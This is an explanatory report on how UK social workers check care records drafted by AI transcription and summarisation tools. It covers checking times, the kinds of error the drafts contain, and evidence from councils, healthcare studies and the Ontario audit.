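# Professional standards for checking AI-generated care records

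## What is an AI-generated care record, and what does checking one involve?

A care record is the official account that a social care or health service keeps of a person's circumstances, its contacts with them and the decisions it makes. Social workers in the UK used to write this account themselves after a visit, from notes and memory. Many now use an AI transcription tool, which records the conversation, turns the speech into text and usually drafts the summary, assessment or form as well. In healthcare, such tools are called ambient scribes. The project page for *Transcribing trust*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, lists summaries, recommendations and documents formatted for a public body's own systems as features that some tools add to basic speech-to-text.

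"AI-generated care record" is a loose phrase, because the software only produces a draft, which enters the care record when a practitioner approves it. Checking the draft means comparing it with some evidence of what happened and correcting any errors before approval.

Councils buy these tools to reduce the time spent on paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for the Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers by their professional body, the British Association of Social Workers. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, spending 29 on computer work or paperwork and 11 face-to-face with children, young people, parents and carers. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) cites a pilot in Swindon in which the time to write up a Care Act assessment,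 which English councils use to establish what support an adult needs, fell from 4 hours to 1.5. Time spent checking AI-generated records reduces savings like these.

### From the home visit to the record

In an invented example, a social worker visits an 82-year-old man after a recent fall to find out what help he needs, and his daughter sits in. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, describes how such a visit becomes a record in the city's adult social care service.

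The worker first asks for verbal consent. If anyone objects, the worker uses pen and paper instead, and the person's access to care does not change. Otherwise the worker opens a web application on a council device and records the conversation. The audio goes to UK servers run by Beam, which makes Magic Notes. There, a speech recognition model from Deepgram, with OpenAI's Whisper as a fallback, converts it into a transcript. Such software looks for the most probable words for a stretch of sound, so it often turns a mumbled phrase into a plausible one instead of leaving a gap.

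A large language model from OpenAI then turns the transcript into a summary. Unlike transcription, this leaves out most of what people said, reducing an hour of talk to a page or two. The summary also has to fit a template. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe tools that summarise assessment meetings into standardised templates, and Newcastle's staff help to design theirs. Fitting a template moves remarks around, so something the man said about his lunch may end up under "nutrition", away from the complaint about his hip that explained it.

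The worker receives the draft and the transcript together, edits them, and copies the text into Eclipse, the council's case management system. The text becomes an official case note at that point, and Newcastle describes no separate approval step. Beam deletes its copies of the audio, transcript and summary within 120 days, while the council keeps the case record for as long as the law requires.

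Dumfries and Galloway Council, in Scotland, works in much the same way. Staff must edit every note and take ownership of it before copying it into the council's system. The council's director of social work, Stephen Morgan, described the arrangement at a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* from CELCIS, a Glasgow research centre for children's care. Morgan compared the tool, "somewhat clumsily" in his words, to a Dictaphone with a typist attached. The comparison fits the transcript better than the summary, because a typist did not choose which parts of the dictation to keep.

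### What the record is for

Most people who will rely on the note of that visit were not there. Council staff will use it to decide whether the man's needs make him eligible for support, and what goes into his care plan. Others may read it for safeguarding, which means protecting children and adults from abuse and neglect. The warning sign there is often a pattern across entries that each looked harmless. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) calls accurate and timely case notes fundamental to safeguarding and decision-making. In children's cases, the record may also reach a court deciding where a child should live. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, asked at the CELCIS webinar how much weight a court should give to a document that may contain AI errors, compared with one that a person wrote by hand.

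Adults who were in care as children also come back and ask for their files. Morgan told the same audience that these files are "a record of their life", not just a social work document. For some, the file may be the fullest account of their childhood that exists.

An error in a document like this can last for years. The next worker reads the old assessment before visiting and reuses its background section in the new one. When the file is condensed into a court report, the same false statement appears in a third document, and a reader cannot easily see that all three repeat an error from one draft. Sharing records with other agencies can spread the error further. In the Local Government Association survey, 49% of English authorities let approved local partners view care records and 38% let them add to the records. Some 71% of authorities receive safeguarding files from bodies such as the police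 and the NHS as email attachments, and a later correction at the source does not change the emailed copies.

The people best placed to notice a mistake seldom see the record while it is in use. Only 5% of authorities had technology that let parents or carers view a child's record, and 4% had technology that let children view their own. The original evidence is also kept for only a limited time, up to 120 days in Newcastle. These facts suggest how errors could spread, but nobody has yet measured how often they do. Bruff said it is difficult to say even how often AI errors occur across the care system.

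### Which tools, and how widely social workers use them

Two products matter most in UK social work. Magic Notes is a specialist tool that Beam launched in 2023, at first for its own caseworkers. Microsoft Copilot is a general-purpose assistant that can also transcribe, and it comes with the office software councils already have.

The most useful recent figures come from the Local Government Association, which surveyed children's services in November and December 2025 and heard from 110 of 151 English authorities. Of these, 79% used AI in children's services. Among those users, 95% had Copilot and 53% had Magic Notes, so roughly four in ten of the authorities that answered had Magic Notes. The Copilot figure covers any use, including drafting emails, so it is weak evidence of how many authorities use Copilot for care records.

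An older figure of 85 local authorities is still cited, but it counts only those using a single tool in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article on the Ada Lovelace Institute's research in social work. Comparing it with the newer survey, which covered only children's services in England, cannot show whether use has grown or declined. Social Enterprise UK, a membership body for businesses like Beam, gives a much larger total for Magic Notes of 65,000 practitioners in over 200 organisations, but this includes central government, health and employment services.

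Fifteen councils use a rival tool, System C's FormFlow, according to the company's *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount*. Suffolk County Council is piloting both Magic Notes and FormFlow, and Copilot is available to everyone, according to *Use of AI*, the council's reply to questions about its recording tools. Colleagues in the same council may therefore be checking drafts from different software.

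The number of councils using the tools is also a poor guide to how many workers use them. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and had about 300 regular users at the time of the webinar. Around a third of social workers use generative AI tools with transcription functions, according to *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025). *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, a summary of research commissioned by the profession's regulator, Social Work England, reports a spring 2025 survey of 155 social workers. In it, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without being directed to. The sample is small, but the second group matters because employers can hardly set rules for checking drafts they do not know about.

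### What to compare a draft with

A practitioner can check a draft against the audio, the transcript, their notes or their memory. Suppose the man in the invented visit said "I can't manage the stairs" and the software transcribed this as "I can manage the stairs". The summary, which is based on that transcript, would then describe him as independent on the stairs.

The record can be checked against the audio, which is the closest thing to what people said and preserves tone, hesitation and (usually) who was speaking. But playing back an hour's visit takes about an hour, and a microphone does not pick up a bruise, an empty fridge or the look a daughter gave before her father answered. Parker asks whether note-taking will come to cover only spoken information and leave out body language, silences and movement.

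The transcript is much quicker to use because a worker can search and skim it. It is good for finding things that the summary left out or added. Its weakness is that the same tool produced both it and the summary. In the stairs example, the two agree, so a worker who compares them will find nothing wrong. Newcastle City Council tells practitioners that they "must review the transcript", an instruction that doesn't specify what to review it against.

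Handwritten notes are independent of the software and can record what the worker saw as well as what people said. But workers tend to stop taking them once they have the tool, because not having to take notes is a large part of its appeal. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, a practitioner describes being fully focused on the client while Magic Notes takes the notes. This benefits the client, but the more a worker trusts the tool during the visit, the less independent evidence there is to check its record against afterwards.

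The remaining source is the worker's memory, which is always available and covers the whole visit, including what nobody said aloud. From memory, a worker should notice a gross invention, such as a reference to suicidal thoughts that never came up. Memory is unreliable for details such as whether the daughter mentioned two falls or three, particularly at the end of a day with four other visits. The draft can also influence memory, since a worker who reads a fluent account of the afternoon may come to remember it that way.

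### Three tasks under one word

"Checking" covers three tasks, and a worker can do one of them well without touching the others.

Correcting misheard words means making the transcript match what people said. Names, dates, doses and negatives matter most. The proper reference is the audio, with notes or memory as a substitute.

Checking whether the summary is faithful means checking that the conversation supports everything in it, that nothing important is missing and that the emphasis is fair. An accurate transcript is enough for this, though it won't show what the worker saw. This is probably the harder of the two checks, because omissions are not visible on the page, while a wrong word often looks odd. Parker similarly says that errors or bias in a summary may be less obvious than errors in a transcript and may do more damage.

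A checker cannot use a recording to establish whether the analysis is the practitioner's own. Suppose the draft ends by stating that the man would benefit from a short period of home care. The transcript may be correct and the summary fair, but the worker may have only read that conclusion and found it reasonable, without reaching it independently. Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, quoted by the Christian charity CARE, argues that writing helps social workers make sense of what they have heard, and that they lose this part of reflective practice if a computer writes for them. In the Research in Practice report's survey, 32% of social workers said they spent no time on reflective practice in a week, so writing up may have been the only reflection some of them did.

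Dumfries and Galloway also has first-line managers check that records are personal to the child or family and do not read as though AI had written them. This is worth doing, but a warm and individual note can still contain factual errors, such as a wrong detail about the stairs.

Practitioners have a duty to check, but no shared description of an adequate check. Newcastle asks for a "thorough review". The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) requires a member of care staff to review any AI-assisted care plan for accuracy. In healthcare, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2026), holds clinicians responsible for verifying AI transcripts and summaries. The first government guidance on AI to cover both children's and adult social care in England followed on 20 November 2026, and the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in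 social care* (2026) presents it as a foundation for further resources. A worker cannot tell from words like "thorough" and "accurate" whether to replay the audio, how much of it to replay, or when to stop. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, and found the principle of a human in the loop almost everywhere. Under this principle, a person must review the output before it takes effect. However, Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that there was "very little consensus" on what that person should do.

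## How long do practitioners spend checking?

*Scribe and prejudice?*, the study Bruff was presenting, is the main source on how long checks take. The Ada Lovelace Institute published it in February 2026. Practitioners said in interviews that checking took them anywhere from about two minutes to an hour or more, but nobody timed the checks.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute study

The 39 interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025 across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with people's legal rights to care. Accounts differ on who was interviewed. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes all the interviewees as social workers, some of them senior staff involved in procurement. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute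 urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* lists frontline social workers and senior managers. At the CELCIS webinar, Bruff also mentioned managers who buy or evaluate the tools and experts from industry and academia. Bruff's account is probably the most reliable, and if it is right, fewer than 39 of the interviewees could describe checking their own drafts.

The study found that councils bought the tools because money and staff were short and backlogs were long. Many ran quick pilots knowing that they had little capacity to evaluate the results. They mostly measured efficiency, through hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting lists. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. A social worker quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine said that the team's conversations were about how much time the tool had saved,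 "rather than a quality aspect". According to CASCAIDr's summary, there was almost no systematic evidence on decisions, professional skills or people's experience of care.

Another finding is that social workers use the same software in different ways. Some record a visit and use the AI summary. Others record it but write their own report. Some never record anyone and instead dictate their notes into the tool afterwards, sometimes while driving. The time saved varied just as widely, from half the time spent producing documents to an occasional two or three minutes.

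Social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools produced, but they disagreed about how risky the tools were and varied widely in how much attention they gave the drafts. Councils also disagreed about where the tools were safe to use. Some barred them from statutory assessments, mental capacity decisions and safeguarding, while others allowed or encouraged them in statutory work if the person consented and the worker reviewed the output. Some police forces prohibited AI recording, so practice could differ between two child protection meetings of the same kind.

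Parker, an associate director at the institute, calls the sample small-scale. It is enough to show that two-minute and hour-long checks both happen, but not which is more common. Most of the social workers used a tool, and those users were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, so the study provides less evidence about people who tried one and gave it up. Nobody on Bruff's list of interviewees receives care.

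People's own accounts of how carefully they work may also be unreliable. The interviewees felt confident of catching AI errors, so none said that errors were getting into their own records. Yet some had seen such errors in the records of colleagues, who were presumably confident too.

### From two minutes to more than an hour

Some social workers described reading the draft for two minutes to catch glaring errors, then pasting it into the council's system. Others checked it line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. Bruff placed the remaining interviewees at many points in between.

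The maximum time practitioners spend checking is uncertain. According to CASCAIDr's summary, some staff spend an hour checking carefully, while Parker writes that some "spent hours". Both may be right, since neither account gives the length of the document or of the conversation behind it. Spending an hour checking a child protection assessment would be very different from spending an hour checking a note of a phone call.

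The vendor's own publicity gives an even shorter time. Beam's *How Kingston Council managed to grow caseloads without increasing workload* quotes a practitioner who took one minute to edit a report that would usually take up to an hour to write. Beam offers this as evidence that the tool works well, which it may be if the draft was short and good, but a practitioner who barely read the draft could truthfully have reported the same editing time.

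The interviews suggest several reasons why checking times vary, though they can't show how much each one contributes. The most obvious is trust in the tool, since people who see little risk in it have little reason to spend an hour looking for mistakes. Some practitioners and managers saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record.

Workload also affects how long practitioners spend checking. CASCAIDr describes staff skimming drafts and pasting them in under extreme time pressure. In one authority that bought a tool to reduce its backlog, social workers got through many more cases but still worked very long hours. Elsewhere, once staff had the software, some junior managers set a number of people they had to see each week. Such targets take up time needed for checking, so Parker wants councils to protect some of the time saved for review.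 Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that Dumfries and Galloway council, by contrast, had not bought its tool to cut costs or raise caseloads. Morgan said that reviewing a draft might sometimes take as long as writing the record by hand, "and that to me is okay".

Some drafts need more work than others. Recordings made in hospitals, or with large families who shout over one another, tend to produce poor drafts. The template also makes a difference. Morgan's general meeting template keeps remarks about the weather and football, which the formal supervision template drops. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* quotes a practitioner whose colleagues had used the tool in meetings about several clients. The tool missed information, and editing the draft did not recover it.

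The effect of training and experience on checking time is harder to interpret. Some interviewees felt they had too little training to benefit from the tools. Morgan warned that new users might have to rewrite whole records until the software adapted to their style. Checks should therefore get shorter with practice, as drafts need less rewriting. But they would also get shorter if practitioners stopped reading the drafts closely, so a fall in checking time could have either cause.

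### What fits into the time

If a visit lasts an hour and people speak at about 150 words a minute, the transcript will be about 9,000 words long. A worker who reads about 240 words a minute would need about 38 minutes to read it once, and would read about 480 words in two minutes.

In a two-minute check of a one-hour visit, a worker would get through only 5% of the transcript, so they cannot check the draft against all of it. They do have time to read a one-page draft once and compare it with what they remember. The table applies the same speeds to longer checks, with five minutes as an intermediate case.

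| Time spent | Memory | Handwritten notes | Transcript (9,000 words) | Audio (60 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | One reading of a one-page draft | A glance at a name or date | 5% | 2 minutes of it |
| 5 minutes | One reading of a two-page draft | A short page, if the draft is short too | 13% | 5 minutes of it |
| 1 hour | Yes | Yes | All of it, with about 22 minutes left for the draft and corrections | All of it once, with no time left for corrections |
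| 2 hours or more | Yes | Yes | All of it | All of it, with pauses to correct |

These are minimum times, because comparing two documents takes longer than reading one, and a transcript full of interruptions is harder to read than ordinary prose. But a worker can make useful checks without reading everything. Two minutes is enough to search the transcript for a medicine and a date of birth, which may be a better use of the time than rereading a fluent summary.

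The time needed for checking also depends on how the worker used the tool. Five minutes of dictation in the car produces about 750 words, which the worker can read in three minutes and compare with what they meant to say, so a two-minute check is nearly adequate. After an hour-long family meeting, a check of that length leaves almost all of the evidence of what was said unexamined.

Real recordings are often shorter than an hour. Beam's *From paperwork to people* describes a Kent County Council pilot in which 29 staff made 366 recordings over eight weeks, totalling 169 hours. The recordings averaged 28 minutes, and a transcript of that length would take about 17 minutes to read at the speeds above. Staff averaged fewer than two recordings a week each, so reading every transcript in full would have taken each of them less than half an hour a week, and replaying all the audio about 45 minutes.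 Full checking would have been practical at that rate, but a worker who records ten such meetings a week would need almost three hours for the reading alone.

### Do the time savings include checking?

Swindon's pilot is the best-known evidence that AI transcription saves social workers time, and the government was still quoting it in November 2026. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports that nineteen social workers and a leadership support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and July 2024. Write-up time fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35. The council also announced a 63% cut in administrative time, but this is probably the write-up saving expressed as a percentage, since 2.5 hours is 62.5% of 4 hours.

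The council does not say whether the 1.5 hours include checking, but they probably include some. One practitioner in the Community Care article said the tool took two minutes to generate a draft, so the other 88 minutes must have been mostly human work. That work could have included adding professional analysis, filling in the rest of the form or rewording sentences, as well as looking for errors.

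The time saved depends heavily on whether the 1.5 hours includes checking. A 35-minute conversation produces about 5,250 words of transcript, which take 22 minutes to read. If the 1.5 hours includes that reading, Swindon's staff could check thoroughly and still save 2.5 hours per assessment. If checking is extra, an hour of it would reduce the saving to 1.5 hours, and the slowest checkers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study would save no time.

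The drop in conversation length from 90 minutes to 35 also needs explaining, because shorter conversations leave less to write up. Some of the drop may have come from workers no longer pausing to take notes. Morgan's staff estimated that note-taking had taken up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings, but cutting 40% from a 90-minute conversation still leaves 54 minutes. Perhaps the pilot included simpler cases or the workers asked fewer questions, either of which would make the write-up quicker even without the software.

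Swindon council evaluated the pilot itself, using baseline studies of time savings and surveys of practitioners, according to *Magic Notes for adult social care*, published by Socitm, a membership body for public-sector technology staff. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* calls this an "independent evaluation". It also gives the old write-up time as "up to" four hours, whereas the council gave four hours as the average. The Department of Health and Social Care gives the new conversation time as 30 minutes, rather than the council's 35. None of these accounts gives a checking time.

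Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied how 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden used Magic Notes over the same period. Beam commissioned the work. They analysed usage and feedback and interviewed 11 practitioners, and Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* (2025) reports that they drew on metadata from more than 900 recordings. Community Care attributes the before-and-after timings to Swindon, so the study does not appear to have measured them again. It did find that editing was sometimes time-consuming, partly because the tool was slow to process alterations, so some of what practitioners call checking time may be waiting time.

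Other councils' figures have similar gaps. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports that social workers estimated savings of 50% to 60% on case notes and assessments, with supervision write-ups falling from 40 minutes to under 10. They regularly altered the drafts to add detail and match their own style, but the case study doesn't report how long this took. Beam's account of the Kingston pilot puts the saving at 68%. In Somerset Council's pilot, practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week. If that estimate excludes checking, reading the transcripts of ten average Kent recordings would reduce it by about a quarter.

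Reports differ on who calculated Ealing's time savings. Community Care says the council calculated a 44% to 50% cut in administrative time for its adult social care staff, while Ealing Nub News' *Ealing Council slashes admin work by 44% with new AI tool* presents the 44% as a finding of a Local Government Association review. A reader of the local story would reasonably think an outside body had measured it.

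Kent comes closest to an independent council evaluation. Beam says that Unity Insights independently evaluated the pilot there. An earlier article about Magic Notes from the trade body techUK (2025) says that Unity Insights "validated" the evaluation, which could mean that it only reviewed somebody else's work. Neither account gives the time practitioners spent checking.

Government estimates for probation have the same weakness. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* describes Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice rolled out to all probation officers in early 2026. The ministry and the prison and probation service forecast that it will save around 450,000 hours a year, but the announcement does not break this figure down into writing time saved and checking time added.

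A better approach is to measure the whole working week. Before adopting Magic Notes, Dumfries and Galloway studied how its children and families social workers spent their time and found that a third of it went on administration. Morgan planned to repeat the study after 12 months of full use. Such a study should include checking whenever it is done, even in the evening, and would show whether social workers still save up to nine hours a week, as reported in the pilot. To show how long checking takes, it would also need to record checking as a separate task.

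### Measured time in healthcare

Hospitals have better data because their electronic record systems log how long clinicians spend on documentation. Researchers can compare clinicians who use an AI scribe with those who don't.

The largest comparison covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in April 2026, and the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises the results. The researchers subtracted the change in other clinicians' time from the change in adopters' time over the same period, which removes trends that affected everyone. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3).

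Their total time in the record system fell by less, 13.4 minutes. Some of the time saved on notes may have gone into other work in the system, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

Sixteen minutes in a working day is far less than Swindon's 2.5 hours per assessment. Much of the difference must come from the documents, since a Care Act assessment is far longer than a typical clinic note, but the comparison group also matters. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time in notes per encounter fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users in the same setting. So 18 seconds of the scribe users' 30-second reduction may have had nothing to do with the scribe. Swindon's announcement mentions no comparison group, so nobody can make the same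 adjustment to its figure.

Smaller studies in the same review found larger effects. Time per encounter was 28.8% lower among 19 clinicians who used their scribe in more than 60% of visits, and 12 dermatologists cut their daily documentation time from 90.1 to 70.3 minutes. Heavy users are probably the people the tool suits best, so their results are a poor guide to how it would work for other clinicians.

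Randomised trials address that problem by assigning the tool by chance. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, another review, describes a trial of two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla. Both improved clinicians' scores on a wellbeing questionnaire, and DAX also reduced their reported workload. However, clinicians can feel less burdened without spending less time on notes, and neither measure shows how carefully anyone read the draft.

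Evidence on editing is more limited. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians conducted simulated consultations with and without a scribe. Documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without the scribe and 11.2% with it. Encounters with the scribe were also shorter on average, even though clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the AI's notes, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore does not establish whether the review cancelled out the time saved on documentation.

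Emergency department doctors may have little time to check AI-generated notes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* analysed 10,336 encounters and found that doctors spent an average of 173 seconds per patient on documentation during their shift when they used a scribe, and 254 seconds when they did not. After adjustment for differences between patients and encounters, the saving was about 73 seconds. The 173 seconds had to cover reading the AI's note, correcting it and writing anything else. A doctor reading at 240 words a minute could read about 690 words in that time, with none left for corrections or other writing.

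The doctors also differed greatly from one another, and these differences accounted for around 39% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. That figure covers all documentation, with and without the scribe, so it doesn't measure checking. Still, it suggests that personal habit explains part of the spread in the social work interviews, and that better software alone would not remove that spread.

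### Why logs show time but not thoroughness

Even a perfect log of editing time would not show how well social workers check drafts. A worker who had a draft open for ten minutes might have spent them comparing it with the transcript or answering the phone.

Software logs can also miss checking altogether, because a worker who compares the draft with handwritten notes leaves no digital trace. Where staff edit the draft in one program and file it in another, as in Newcastle, each program's log covers only part of the work.

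The number of edits gives limited evidence of how carefully a worker checked a draft. An unchanged draft may have been perfect, or the worker may never have read it. Kingston's staff often reword drafts in their own style, and a worker could change 40 sentences this way and still miss a wrong date.

A Melbourne hospital study, *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, used a more informative design. Over 28 days in 2025, researchers collected three versions of each consultation: the transcript, the AI's uncorrected note and the note the clinician finally put in the patient's record. Comparing the two notes shows what the clinician changed. Comparing the final note with the transcript shows which errors the clinician missed, except those caused by mistakes in the transcript itself, which would require the audio to find.

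## What errors do AI drafts contain?

How long a check should take depends partly on which errors it has to find. Some errors start in the transcript, when the software mishears a word or credits it to the wrong person. Others start when the language model summarises the transcript. The table gives an example of each main kind of error from the invented visit to the 82-year-old man and his daughter. The last column shows what a worker would find by comparing the draft with the transcript.

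| Kind of error | What happened at the visit | What the draft says | Does the transcript reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | He says he takes 15 mg of a medicine | "Takes 50 mg" | No, it contains the same mistake |
| Wrong speaker | His daughter says she can't cope with the nights | "He cannot cope with the nights" | No, if the transcript also names the wrong speaker |
| Hallucination | Nobody mentions alcohol | "Drinks occasionally" | Yes |
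| Omission | He says he has stopped having baths | Nothing about bathing | Yes, if the worker reads that part |
| Lost negation | "I don't want carers coming in" | "Would like carers to visit" | Yes |
| Lost uncertainty | "I might have left the gas on once" | "Leaves the gas on" | Yes |
| Changed tone | "I get fed up on my own" | "Experiences social isolation" | Yes, though the worker may see nothing wrong |
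| Unsupported inference | He has a sore hip and he has had a fall | "Fell because of hip pain" | Yes |

### Cases from social work

Most reported cases come from social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed in 2025. In one, a child described parents fighting, and the tool produced "fishfingers or flies or trees". A reader would notice the error but could not tell what the child had said unless they remembered it or still had the audio. A hurried worker might delete the phrase, and the record would then lose the child's account of fighting at home.

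One worker said transcripts often included "gibberish", according to Professional Social Work Magazine, and Parker mentions gibberish around names. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that transcription could insert "foul language or other irrelevant words". These errors are embarrassing, but readers are unlikely to believe them. A plausible error, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 15 mg, is more dangerous because it is harder to notice.

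The most serious hallucination in these accounts was in a draft that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the person had never talked about it. The social worker caught the error before filing the note and said it could have had implications "further on down the road" if it had been left in. CARE writes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records. This case is good evidence that the tools can produce such an error, but weaker evidence that one has reached somebody's file.

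Less serious mistakes have reached files. Another social worker described a child's file that contained wrong names and someone talking about their cat, because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. The tool may have transcribed the remark about the cat perfectly, but it should have been left out of the file. Software can't easily filter out such remarks, because a pet is sometimes relevant, for example when an older man refuses to go into hospital because nobody would feed his cat.

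Several social workers disliked the drafts' language, calling it "very academic and very formal" and less person-centred, meaning that it did less to present someone as an individual. CASCAIDr adds that the clinical style made AI-generated text instantly recognisable. In *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, which covers practice in England as well as training, social workers and employers listed changes to people's voices in case records among the risks. If a draft changed a man's "I get fed up on my own" to "experiences social isolation", he might still get the same service, but his daughter would not recognise him in the new wording.

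Asking an AI tool to fix a document's tone can introduce new errors. When one social worker used AI to make a document more person-centred, the redraft included words that nobody had said. A model working only from the document can't add true personal details that are missing from it.

Some errors fit more than one row of the table. Suppose a woman says she isn't sleeping and the draft records that she has anxiety. A social worker who had seen her might have drawn the same inference, and could explain it if she objected. In the draft, the inference looks like something she reported.

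### How often drafts contain errors

The most detailed count of errors comes from healthcare. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock GP consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts (the instructions given to the model). Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and searched the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

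The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. They also found that the notes omitted relevant information from 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%. They classed 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

These percentages sound low because they are rates per sentence, but a worker approves whole notes. The average note had about 29 sentences, so there were roughly two hallucinations for every five notes and almost four omissions in each note. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes, and about two major omissions for every three.

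Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major errors (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that they made up about three-quarters of all major errors. A worker who checks a draft only for invented statements would therefore miss most of the serious problems.

The study's definition of hallucination covers several rows of the table above. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, in which the note contradicted a relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. The equivalent error in a care record might be a care plan that lists a woman as having agreed to respite care when she has refused it.

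Changing the prompt made a large difference to the number of errors, even with the same model. One rewrite reduced major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note led to 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in an experiment that used a structured prompt alone. At councils such as Newcastle, where staff help to design the templates, a new template could therefore change how many errors the drafts contain.

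Everyone who wrote the study worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product, and had an interest in showing that careful engineering makes such notes safe. The company paid doctors £5 a note to label the errors, and its own senior clinicians reviewed the labels. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may make fewer errors or different ones. But the doctors judged the notes against the transcript, so the error rates exclude anything that a speech recogniser would have misheard.

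### The Ontario tests

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports tests of commercial AI scribes by Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency. The agency was choosing which scribes to approve for doctors and other health workers. It sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes the vendors returned.

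All 20 AI scribes that Supply Ontario approved had produced errors. Nine invented content, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody mentioned in the recordings. Some notes included "no masses found", which a later doctor would read as the result of an examination. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

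These figures count products, not notes, so they do not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The tests show that the problem was not confined to a few poor products, but with only two recordings per product, they cannot show how often a given scribe repeats a mistake.

The scribes may also have performed worse in practice than in the tests. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have processed a recording several times and sent the best result. Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. Accuracy had no pass mark, so a scribe could have scored zero on it and still been approved. The approved scribes averaged 12 out of 20.

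The audit came out in May 2026, but the approved list dates from April 2025, so the tests are at least 20 months old. The published results do not identify the models behind the products. The vendors have probably updated their software since the tests, and a doctor in Ontario using one of these scribes today might see fewer errors, or the same ones.

Ontario's minister for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had come up during testing and that doctors oversee everything the tools produce, according to a legal article on Mondaq. The article also quotes Will Falk, a policy fellow at the standards organisation CSA Group, as saying that the industry had known for years that scribes from 2024 hallucinated and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Neither man disputed the errors, and both relied on doctors to catch them, but the tests did not measure whether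 doctors do. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes argued that the audit's more important finding was how much the agency had relied on vendors' unverified claims.

### Real conversations in nursing homes

Koeszegi (2026) reports a project in Austrian nursing homes that used real conversations, unlike the GPT-4 study and the Ontario tests. Over 15 months, 24 care workers and 19 residents helped develop a prototype that writes care documentation from audio. The team first used four mock interactions to check whether the system worked at all, then recorded 40 real ones between care workers and residents.

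Every summary contained information useful for the care record, but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. The system also drew incorrect inferences. The study, published in November 2026, is the most recent of these results and the closest to social care.

The finding combines inaccurate and irrelevant content, so a summary with no false statements would still count if it included a chat about the weather. The system was also a prototype, and a finished product might do better. But conversation during care is probably harder to summarise than a GP consultation. A GP and a patient mostly talk about the reason for the appointment, whereas a care worker helping a resident to get dressed may talk about breakfast, a grandson and a painful shoulder within a minute or two, and only the shoulder clearly belongs in the record.

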